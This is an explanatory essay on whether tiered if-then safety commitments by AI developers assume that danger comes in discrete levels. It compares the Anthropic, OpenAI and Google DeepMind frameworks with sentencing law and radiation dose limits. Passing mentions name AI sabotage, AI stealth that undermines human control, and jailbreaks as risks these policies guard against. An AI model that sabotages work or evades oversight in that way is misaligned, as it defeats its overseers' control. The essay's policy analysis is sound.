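# Do tiered if-then commitments assume that AI danger comes in discrete levels?

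## What a tiered if-then commitment is

Tiered if-then commitments are promises, made mostly by companies that build advanced AI models, to add safeguards when a model reaches certain named levels of ability. Critics argue that if each small gain in ability makes a model slightly more dangerous, a policy that stays the same over a long stretch and then changes a great deal at one point is a poor match for the danger. The objection matters because the approach has spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, lists twelve developers with policies of this kind, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Naver and Nvidia.

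In an if-then commitment, a developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying development or release if it needs time to prepare them. The "if" half contains a capability threshold, a named level of ability at which the policy calls for more safeguards. Abilities are hard to observe directly, so a trigger sets the policy in motion, either a test result or a judgement by the people in charge. A developer may deliberately set the trigger below the threshold. A tier is the set of safeguards that applies between one capability threshold and the next.

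### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on early versions of the idea in 2023, gave a full example of an if-then commitment about chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser, anyone with access to it would no longer need that expertise.

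The capability threshold in the example, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the primer's notes, Karnofsky roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. He counts a chance of, for instance, more than 10 percent as substantial. He doesn't define "catastrophic" exactly, but gives the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point.

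To settle whether a model has this capability, researchers would give two groups of novices the same basic equipment, give one group the model as well, tell both to make and release the weapon, and count the successes. That experiment is too dangerous to run, so Karnofsky considers substitutes. Researchers could set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people, though this is still slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise participants over chat, while a control group works without advice. This doesn't test any actual model, but it shows where novices get stuck and when advice helps, and the transcripts can supply questions for quick automated tests. For example, a question might ask a model to look at a photo of a participant's half-finished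 work and identify what has gone wrong.

The cheapest tests, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, measure knowledge of chemistry and biology. They are deliberately easier than coaching a novice through building a weapon, so a model that does badly on them probably cannot do that, but a model that does well may or may not be able to. Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't try hard enough, since different prompting, further training or extra tools can bring out abilities that a first attempt missed. They can overestimate it if it has memorised similar questions from its training data.

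The "then" half of the example requires two safeguards. First, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting this kind of advice from it. Karnofsky suggests having a team of testers try to break these protections and certify them only if the attempts fail. Second, the developer must store the model so securely that a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. For this, he points to security guidelines from the research organisation RAND. The first safeguard is of little use without the second, because anyone holding the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

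A developer that cannot manage both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development earlier, at the first warning signs that the threshold is near.

Such a rule is appealing partly because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on it. Someone who expects them soon would expect important safeguards soon, while someone who expects them in fifty years, or never, would expect to commit to little more than some testing. The rule also helps with planning, because a developer that forecasts when its models will reach the threshold can work out when it will need the security staff.

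Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold, the standard teaching example, draws a sharp line across a continuous quantity. A novice's chance of success can take any value, and a model that raises it to 9 percent is almost as worrying as one that raises it to 11 percent. Karnofsky doesn't suggest that the danger changes abruptly at 10 percent; he needed to put the line somewhere. The example doesn't show that the line is a good idea, but it does make a threshold alone harder to read as a claim that danger comes in discrete levels.

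### How three companies arrange their tiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It called the policy's tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the standards for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. Each of the four biosafety levels is a set of laboratory practices and equipment. Laboratories use the levels to know which rules to follow, and presumably nobody believes that pathogens come in exactly four degrees of danger.

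The AI version worked similarly. ASL-2 was the set of safeguards for models without the worrying capabilities, and ASL-3 was a stricter set that covered both misuse and theft of the weights. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 was appropriate. If the model had passed a threshold, the company could do so only once ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, because it had found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

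After revisions in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the ASL labels only for safeguards that protect existing models. For future models, a table pairs each of four capability thresholds with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the second, more ambitious set for the whole industry but will not promise to follow it alone. The second set is therefore weaker than the "then" in Karnofsky's example, which binds the developer itself to wait. This is version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July, which Anthropic still listed as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

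OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and applies them separately to biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The original version had four, from "low" to "critical". OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It kept using the old levels in the meantime. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level in any area.

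The third scheme, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), mainly uses Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. The April version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

| Company | Level | What puts a model there | What the policy then calls for |
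|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels (existing models only) | The safeguards the model already has | Safeguards at least as strong as the present ones |
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds (future models) | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; capacity for sabotage in high-stakes settings; automation of research | A company plan for each threshold, plus a stricter recommendation for the whole industry |
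| OpenAI | High | Abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm | Security controls during development; in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also protection against misuse before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Abilities that open a new kind of route to severe harm, without ready precedent | Safeguards during development too; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |
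| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Levels | Weapons help that risks significant harm; enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control | An assessment of the remaining risk, with safeguards in proportion |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Abilities in weapons, cyberattack, manipulation or AI research that could lead to severe harm | The same, plus a structured safety argument and a recommended level of security |

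The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are similar. Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks for help to actors with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". None of the three gives a figure like Karnofsky's 10 percent. "Significantly" and "meaningful" are matters of judgement, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same model meets a threshold.

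The word "tier" also suggests more order than these documents have. OpenAI rates models separately in each area, so the same model can be High in cybersecurity and below High in biology. Google DeepMind recommends the same security for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, and recommends more only for the two levels that concern AI research, where it thinks a stolen model could help a thief build much more powerful ones.

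### Two pictures of the same risk

The dispute is about the shape of the risk curve, which plots expected harm against capability with safeguards held fixed. When a developer crosses a threshold and tightens its protections, the harm people face should drop at that point, regardless of how the underlying danger is changing. Holding safeguards fixed separates what the model could do from the effect of the policy.

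Suppose that capability ran along a scale from 10 to 100, which it does not, and that a policy had thresholds at 40 and 70. On a stepped curve, expected harm might be 1 unit below 40, jump to 10 at 40, and jump to 100 at 70. On a smooth curve, harm might grow tenfold with every 30 points of capability, passing through 1 at 25, 10 at 55 and 100 at 85. The smooth curve rises slowly at first and then more steeply, but a small gain in capability never brings a large jump in harm.

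If the staircase is right, a model at 41 is ten times as dangerous as one at 39, and it makes sense for the policy to treat them differently. On the smooth curve, their expected harms are about 3.4 and 2.9, yet the policy requires a new set of safeguards for the model at 41 and treats the one at 39 the same as a model at 10. The mismatch is larger within a tier. Models at 41 and 69 are equally dangerous on the staircase, but on the smooth curve the one at 69 carries more than eight times the expected harm, and the policy requires the same safeguards for both.

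That objection is easy to confuse with a different point about discreteness, which concerns how the harm arrives. Karnofsky grants that if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents rather than through a few discrete catastrophes. But even when the harm would come from a single event, such as a pandemic that starts with one released pathogen, the probability of that event can rise by a tenth of a percentage point with each slightly better model. Expected harm then rises smoothly.

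A smooth curve can also be very steep. Suppose nearly all of the rise happened between 38 and 42, because at about that point models became able to explain the one step that had defeated every novice. The curve would still be continuous, but developers do not release a model for every point on the scale. A company whose last model was at 35 and whose next was at 45 would see what looked like a sudden jump.

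## What the commitments do and do not assume about risk

Named levels are easy to misread. If a company announces that its model is at level 2 and that dangerous models start at level 3, many people will conclude that a model just below level 3 is safe and one just above it is dangerous. But if risk rises smoothly with capability, the two models pose nearly the same risk.

One version of this objection comes from Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, which examines the first edition of Anthropic's policy. Kasirzadeh treats the policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company estimates it from things it can observe, such as test scores, and assigns the model a level. The levels are an ordinal measure, which means that, like gold, silver and bronze medals, they rank models but don't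 show how far apart they are. Kasirzadeh asks whether the levels reflect the real risk and whether different evaluators would assign the same ones. Kasirzadeh is particularly worried about false negatives, where a model is put in too low a level and released with too little protection.

The forum post *brackets are a bad way to regulate*, which isn't about AI, makes the general complaint more bluntly. Under US federal trafficking law, 499 grams of cocaine carries no mandatory minimum sentence, 500 grams carries a minimum of five years, and 5 kilograms carries a minimum of ten. The post recommends replacing brackets with a formula that raises the penalty with the amount.

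Legal scholars have worked this out in more detail. Adam Kolber's *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) asks when the law should turn gradual differences into sudden consequences. A draft of the paper, quoted in a Stanford Law School workshop announcement (2012), said that law often "amplifies modest differences in conduct into wildly different legal outcomes". In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), Kolber calls a relationship smooth when a gradual change in the input brings a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is bumpy when a gradual change sometimes does nothing and sometimes has a dramatic effect, as with an ordinary light switch. Tiered safety policies are bumpy in this sense, and so is an Arkansas sentencing rule under which selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, while selling them at 1,001 feet adds nothing. Kolber calls the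 gap between the outcome someone deserves and the nearest one available "rounding error".

Bumpy rules do the most damage when the line is hard to place. Kolber (2021) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that a small mistake in placing the line slightly distorts the result under a smooth rule, but can distort it enormously under a bumpy one. AI developers face the bumpy case, because a whole set of safeguards depends on whether a model gives "significant" help with a weapon. They don't know exactly where such help begins, and their tests are imprecise.

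Kasirzadeh adds that several models might each stay below a threshold and together exceed it. On the smooth curve in the earlier example, two models at 39 have a combined expected harm of about 5.9 units, if their harms simply add up, while a single model at 41 has 3.4. The policy would require new safeguards only for the single model. On the staircase that would be the right result, because the pair would have 2 units of expected harm and the single model 10.

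The objection contains several complaints that need separate answers. A tiered policy might rest on a belief that risk jumps at the threshold, or that someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Or it might only require that a company add many safeguards at once instead of a few at a time. A developer could accept any of these assumptions without the others.

### Whether risk jumps at the threshold

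The 2023 wording comes closest to claiming that risk jumps between levels. In Anthropic's first policy, "safety level" referred to both a class of models and a set of safeguards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which borrowed the scheme to sort AI systems, describes ASL-1 systems as posing "no meaningful catastrophic risk". ASL-2 systems show early signs of dangerous abilities, but their risks still look bounded. ASL-3 systems substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the levels above bring "qualitative escalations". A reader of that summary could reasonably conclude that danger rises in discrete steps and that systems at the lowest level are harmless.

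OpenAI's Critical level, which involves a new kind of route to severe harm, is somewhat similar. But a new route can open gradually. The first model able to attempt it might succeed one time in a thousand, in which case expected harm would start near zero.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped sorting models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It redefined an ASL as a group of technical and operational safeguards and introduced capability thresholds as a separate concept, so the label "ASL-3" from then on described a model's protections.

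The same revision shows that one of the original thresholds was provisional. The 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and adapt without human help. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, which suggests that it had not found a jump in risk at that level.

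In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It was dropping a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. In the same update it split its threshold for AI research in two and added one for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Thresholds for different dangers didn't fall into shared levels, since a model might pass one in AI research while still far from the next in biology. The statement is therefore evidence against general levels of AI danger, but it leaves open whether harm jumps at any single threshold.

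In the current version of its policy, Anthropic expects that a developer's case for safety against sabotage by AI systems may be fairly simple while the risk is "merely plausible", and will need more kinds of evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. For automated research, it suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding versions of the same safeguards might be sensible. Neither remark fits the assumption that risk is constant below a threshold and constant above it.

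Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that developers typically define thresholds to be "decision relevant", meaning that beyond them a developer needs extra safeguards to hold or release the model safely. The researchers expect the choice of thresholds to change as the rest of society adapts to more capable AI. A threshold defined this way marks where a developer's decision changes, so it would make sense whether risk rises smoothly or in jumps.

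*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that companies base thresholds on capabilities because these, though an "imperfect proxy for risk", are easier to evaluate than the risk itself. The paper treats a capability threshold as a kind of risk acceptance criterion, a statement of how much risk someone is prepared to accept. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives thresholds for misuse from expected harm, which does not require risk to jump at any point.

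Critics can fairly complain that many of the policies don't specify how risk changes with capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework defined its thresholds as capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", without a probability or a measure of severity. Such a threshold is compatible with risk that rises smoothly or in steps, and outsiders cannot tell which the company assumes.

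At least one threshold is tied to a suspected change in how events unfold. Anthropic wants its threshold for automated research to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", when AI greatly speeds up the work of making better AI. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. If effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled pace. Anthropic worries that progress would then probably accelerate further. Risk could then rise extremely steeply, though not necessarily in a discrete jump. Anthropic also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

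Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also notes, as a limitation of its August assessment, that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A model's abilities could jump with scale even if harm rose smoothly with ability. Such a jump would be a problem for a tiered policy, because a model could pass the threshold between one round of tests and the next.

Even Kasirzadeh reads Anthropic's first policy as based on the premise that the potential for catastrophe grows in proportion to capability. On that reading, Anthropic assumed the risk was rising all along, and the question is how well its levels measured the rise.

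### Whether anyone can tell when a model has crossed

The early policies were more optimistic about tests chosen in advance. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, the trigger for dangerous autonomy was passing at least half of a set of tasks. The October 2024 revision replaced such triggers with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic's reasons were that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or go off too early, and that its best tests changed often.

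When Anthropic announced the revision, one commenter objected that the "if" in the commitment now depended on the judgement of executives with a strong incentive to release. Another pointed out that the old policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and that the executives' role was to approve or reject an argument that a model was below the threshold. The first commenter withdrew those parts of the complaint, but still found the new conditions less objective than the old ones.

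Experience has since made the optimism harder to defend. Anthropic admitted in *responsible scaling policy v3*, its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds, but it could not say with confidence whether they had passed them.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave his own view in a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to stop companies from imposing significant risk, but late enough that a campaign for global action would have a realistic chance. His example is the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic switched on in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling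 evidence that the risk was high.

A company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. This gap is mostly a matter of evidence and politics, but a smooth rise in harm may help to explain it. If harm instead leapt tenfold at one point, signs of danger would presumably pile up soon after models passed it. Karnofsky hopes the commitments will reduce risk in increments. He rejects the all-or-nothing view that the world will either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face near-certain disaster.

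A tiered policy can work even if no one can tell exactly when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 rule allowed a model to stay on ASL-2 safeguards only while it was clearly below the threshold. Noticing when that is no longer clear is easier than showing that the model is above the threshold. Proof that a model has crossed a threshold matters more when a company wants others to act. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its own uncertainty had weakened its case to the rest of the industry.

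### Why the safeguards come in packages

When a threshold is criticized as arbitrary, a common answer is that other laws have arbitrary thresholds too. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) gave this answer in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising California on AI. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments, which represent only the two writers' views. They grant that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, since characteristics are "more often continuous than binary". Governments set limits anyway, because a threshold helps aim a rule at the cases that need it.

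Arnold and Bernardo were defending thresholds in law, and they stressed the need to update them because they expect any threshold to go out of date. But their point about speed limits also applies to companies' promises. A driver can obey a limit of 65 without believing that driving at 66 is a different kind of act.

The comparison leaves out how much should change at the limit, though. Kolber, who also uses speeding as an example, compares a flat fine of $100 with a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit. Both laws need a limit, but a driver one mile per hour over it pays $100 under the first and $10 under the second. So even if the law has to draw a line somewhere, "the lines need not have such dramatic effects", as Kolber puts it. Similarly, an AI company can defend having a threshold and still need to explain why so much changes there.

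Kolber distinguishes how precisely a law describes its threshold ("sixty miles per hour" or "an unsafe speed") from how abruptly the consequences change at that threshold. The AI companies mostly describe their thresholds imprecisely, with words like "significantly", but the consequences still change abruptly. Once the people in charge decide that a model has crossed a threshold, the full set of safeguards applies.

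Kolber accepts that some bumpiness may be worth having, because it can make cases easier to decide, limit officials' discretion and give people fair notice of the rules. Similar reasons apply to AI companies. Testing takes a lot of work, and Anthropic found that full assessments every three months led its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, so it moved to every six months, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. A policy that adjusted safeguards after every small gain in ability would presumably need more testing still. The case for limiting discretion is also strong, since a company about to release a profitable model is badly placed to judge how much protection it can skip. Security staff also need to know well in advance what they will have to build.

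Some responses also can't be partial. A commenter on *brackets are a bad way to regulate* replied that a court cannot send anyone "90% to jail". A company either publishes a model's weights or keeps them private. Other protections work poorly when only partly in place. Karnofsky recounts that to make Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, staff had to build screening programs into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same screens. A gap in any of these places could let an attacker through.

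These obstacles are familiar in law. *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* accepts that smooth relationships are preferable but describes the doctrinal and practical difficulties of achieving them. Still, many AI safeguards can be stronger or weaker. A developer can screen for more topics, vet more of its users or monitor more of what the model does.

Anthropic's revisions suggest that it regarded its packages of safeguards as a convenience. In October 2024 it described its aim as "proportional protection", with safeguards that scale with the potential risk. It replaced much of the detailed list for ASL-3 with results that the safeguards had to achieve, and allowed different safeguards for internal use and for trusted users. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people gaining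 access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. By 2026 it considered fixed lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". It now prefers to set out what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems.

A tiered commitment groups safeguards into packages and requires someone to notice when a model is approaching a threshold. It does not require risk to jump at that threshold, so the objection that tiers assume discrete levels of danger mostly fails as a criticism of what companies believe. The objection is stronger as a criticism of how much safeguards increase from one tier to the next. If a developer could easily tighten its monitoring a little with each new model, being some way from the next threshold is a poor reason to wait.

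## Why a fixed limit can suit a risk that rises smoothly

A developer can adopt a capability threshold without believing that risk jumps there, but the threshold might still be a bad idea. Pointing to other laws with arbitrary limits is a weak defence, and a short calculation gives a better one. Suppose safeguards come as a package that costs about the same whenever a developer adopts it. Then, even if risk rises smoothly with capability, the best policy is to adopt none of the package below a certain capability level and all of it above that level.

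### The calculation

Let c be a model's capability and r(c) the yearly probability that the model causes a catastrophe, which rises smoothly with c. Let L be the catastrophe's cost in dollars to everyone it would hurt. The package removes a fraction e of the risk and costs k dollars a year, including what the developer spends and what users lose when safeguards block something harmless.

Without the package, the expected loss is L × r(c) a year. The package removes a fraction e of that loss, so it pays for itself when

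e × L × r(c) ≥ k

or equivalently when r(c) is at least k / (e × L). That last quantity is a fixed number. Since r keeps rising, it passes the number once and stays above it, so the best rule is a cut-off. The response jumps because the developer has a yes-or-no choice, and the risk plays no part in the jump.

In an invented example, the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the package removes 80 percent of the risk for $400 million a year. The cut-off is a yearly probability of $400 million divided by $800 billion, or 0.05 percent. If the probability starts at 0.01 percent and doubles with each unit of capability, it reaches 0.05 percent when 2^c = 5, at c = 2.32.

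| Capability c | Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected loss the package avoids | Net benefit of the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | $80 million | −$320 million |
| 1 | 0.02% | $160 million | −$240 million |
| 2 | 0.04% | $320 million | −$80 million |
| 2.32 | 0.05% | $400 million | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08% | $640 million | $240 million |
| 4 | 0.16% | $1,280 million | $880 million |

The total cost to society doesn't jump at the cut-off either. It is $500 million a year just below the cut-off, all of it expected loss, and the same just above, where safeguards cost $400 million and the expected loss is $100 million.

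This somewhat weakens Kolber's warning that a small mistake in placing a line can badly distort the result. A model a tenth of a unit on the wrong side of this cut-off gets the whole package when it should have none, or none when it should have all of it. But the mistake costs only about $28 million a year, because the package's benefit near the line roughly equals its cost. In Kolber's sentencing examples, one defendant bears the entire jump in punishment and nothing offsets it. Large mistakes cost much more, even with the package. A model one full unit above the cut-off without the package costs society $400 million a year more than it should, while a model one unit below with the package wastes $200 million. Being a unit late costs twice as much as being a unit early because the risk doubles with each unit.

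### Several tiers as an approximation

Real policies have more than one tier, and some safeguards can be stronger or weaker. Suppose protection could rise continuously, and the ideal level rose in a straight line from 0 for the weakest models to 1 for the strongest. A policy with n equal tiers replaces this line with a series of steps.

If each of the n tiers provides the right protection for the middle of its band, the error is never more than 1/(2n). Errors within a band are spread evenly from −1/(2n) to 1/(2n), so the average squared error is 1/(12n²). The squared error is a sensible measure because, when loss varies smoothly with the level of protection, the loss from a small error grows roughly with its square. Doubling the number of tiers therefore cuts the average loss to a quarter.

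A safety policy would not normally set each tier's protections for the middle of its band, though, since every model in the upper half would then have too little protection. If each tier must protect enough for the most capable model in its band, the other models get more protection than they need. With n tiers, the average excess is 1/(2n), so doubling the number of tiers only halves it.

| Number of tiers | Mean squared error, tiers set at mid-band | Average over-protection, tiers set for the top of the band |
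|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tiers. Each new tier also costs money, because staff have to design it, build tests for it and train people to run it. Suppose a single mid-band tier would waste $120 million a year through poor fit, and every tier costs $5 million a year to maintain. Counting both waste and maintenance, three tiers would cost about $28.3 million a year, four would cost $27.5 million and five would cost $29.8 million, so four would be best. With numbers like these, a company could believe that risk rises entirely smoothly and still choose a handful of tiers.

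OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, divide models into three bands. The comparison with the table is loose, partly because the highest band has no upper limit. Nobody can provide safeguards good enough for every model above Critical, however capable, so the policy will eventually need another level or a different method.

### When a cut-off is the wrong rule

The case for a single cut-off weakens if a developer can buy protection a little at a time. In the example, suppose that each extra dollar removes the same small proportion of the remaining risk, and that $400 million still removes 80 percent of the risk in total. The developer should keep spending until the next dollar would avoid less than a dollar of expected loss. It would start spending at about c = 1.31, well before the old cut-off, raise its annual spending by about $172 million with each unit of capability, and reach $400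 million only at about c = 3.64.

At the old cut-off of 2.32, it would be spending about $174 million and would have removed half the risk. Spending and expected loss would total about $422 million, compared with $500 million under the all-or-nothing rule. That $78 million gap is the largest between 1.31 and 3.64. In this example, the fixed limit wastes some money but isn't disastrous. It also leaves people with no added protection over a range where some protection would have been cheap.

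Not knowing r is a more serious problem. The calculation shows that a best cut-off exists but doesn't help find it. Uncertainty doesn't automatically justify waiting. Suppose the yearly probability at c = 0 is equally likely to be 0.001 percent or 0.1 percent. A developer sure of the lower figure would wait until c = 5.64, while one who gave both equal weight would use the average, 0.0505 percent, and adopt the package immediately, because the higher figure accounts for nearly all of the expected loss. Two developers who agree on everything except the weights could therefore set thresholds more than five units apart. Errors in measuring c are a separate difficulty, which the next section covers.

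Because of switching costs, a developer also needs one line for adding safeguards and a lower one for removing them. If the package needs a one-off investment of $2 billion and capital costs 5 percent a year, adopting it a year early costs an extra $100 million. The developer should therefore wait until the probability reaches 0.0625 percent, at c = 2.64. But if the estimated probability later fell to 0.055 percent, a developer that had already built the safeguards should keep them, since running them costs less than they save. Between 0.05 and 0.0625 percent, the right decision depends on whether the developer has already built the safeguards.

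The calculation also depends on e staying constant. If more capable models are better at getting around a package of safeguards, the fraction of risk it removes will shrink as the risk grows, and above some level the package might no longer be worth its cost. The developer would then need different safeguards, and a threshold that triggered only the old ones would do little good.

### Radiation

Radiation protection is probably the best place to check this reasoning, because its specialists have spent decades setting limits on a hazard they treat as having no safe level. Nearly all national radiation rules are based on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity.

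Radiation damages tissue, such as the skin, only at large doses above a threshold. It can also cause cancer, and for this risk protection specialists use the linear no-threshold model, in which the added chance of cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. According to advice from the UK government, the ICRP applies this model to doses below 100 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of dose weighted for biological effect). The model is partly a working assumption, because the evidence at such doses is thin. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so the few extra deaths that a small dose might cause are hard to detect.

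The ICRP recommends limiting radiation workers to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50, and the public to 1 mSv a year. In its 1990 recommendations, the ICRP explained how it chose the worker limit. It estimated the effects of receiving each of four doses every year for 47 years. The chance of dying from the radiation was 1.8 percent at 10 mSv a year, 3.6 percent at 20, 5.3 percent at 30 and 8.6 percent at 50. The average loss of life expectancy rose from 0.2 years to 1.1.

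Those figures give no particular reason to choose 20. The ICRP looked for a dose whose consequences were "just short of unacceptable" and admitted that the approach was "inevitably subjective". It found no single measure that could settle the choice. It described a dose limit as a chosen boundary in the region between unacceptable and tolerable risks.

The previous limit had been 50 mSv a year. On the data available in 1977, receiving that dose every year of a working life gave a 2.9 percent chance of death. By 1990 the estimate was 8.6 percent, though over a slightly longer working life. When the whole risk curve moves up, the cut-off calculation would give a lower limit, although the ICRP had also changed its method. The United States considered the new recommendation but kept its worker limit at 50 mSv. Two expert bodies can evidently accept a similar curve and set different limits.

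Besides dose limits, the ICRP uses constraints, which are lower caps for planning the dose from a single source, and reference levels, which do a similar job in emergencies and for radiation that is already present. Its 2007 recommendations state that neither represents "a demarcation between 'safe' and 'dangerous'" or a step change in a person's risk. That passage doesn't cover dose limits, but the 1990 account of how the ICRP chose them supports the same reading.

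Even below the limit, employers must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. The ICRP distinguishes this from pushing doses as low as possible, since protection uses resources that could do good elsewhere. It also declines to set in advance a dose below which employers can stop looking for reductions. A hospital can thicken a shield or shorten a shift, and each improvement is worth making as long as it prevents enough harm to justify its cost. The calculation recommends roughly the same approach for safeguards that a developer can buy a little at a time.

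The ICRP gave two reasons for a dose limit in 1990. A limit protects workers when someone misjudges what is reasonable, and it covers people who do several jobs, each within its own cap. The ICRP was also worried about fairness, because weighing total costs against total benefits could leave a few people with far more radiation than everyone else. Caps on individual doses prevent that. None of these reasons depends on a jump in harm.

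In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, proposed keeping its dose limits but dropping ALARA, the duty to reduce doses below those limits where reasonable. President Trump had ordered it in 2025 to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The NRC found no suitable replacement for the linear model and proposed to go on using it. It objected to how ALARA had been used in practice, saying that licence holders and inspectors had often applied it to tiny doses "without a reasonable stopping point".

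In place of ALARA, the NRC would use a "graded approach," with fixed duties that begin at fixed doses. An employer would have to train workers whom it expects to receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor the individual doses of those it expects to receive more than 5. It could continue exposing a worker above the 50 mSv limit only under special procedures. The NRC would set these tiers even though it treats risk as rising in a straight line with dose, because a fixed number leaves no room for argument about when a duty starts. Most of these duties already exist in its rules, so the bigger change is the loss of ALARA's open-ended duty.

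The executive order also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits. This could lead to a pass-or-fail test, in which an employer would mostly just have to show that doses were under the limit. The NRC decided that the science did not support such a test, because it would require a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and researchers have not established one. A 2020 analysis that the NRC cited suggests that even if such a dose exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, far below the American worker limit. So the NRC accepted a fixed limit for a risk that rises smoothly, but did not accept that staying under it was enough.

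The NRC suggests a price of $5,200 per person-rem for deciding whether an extra protective measure is worthwhile. A person-rem is 10 mSv received by one person, or the same total shared among several. The price is the value placed on preventing a death multiplied by the chance that the dose causes a fatal cancer, so it takes the place of both L and r. Consider a shield that blocks 80 percent of the radiation reaching a group of workers and costs $41,600 a year. It is worth buying if the group would otherwise receive at least 10 person-rem a year, because 0.8 × 10 × $5,200 is $41,600. This 10 person-rem threshold is the cut-off from the invented example in a form that a safety officer could use. The NRC observed that companies' own benchmarks vary widely and are generally well above its price.

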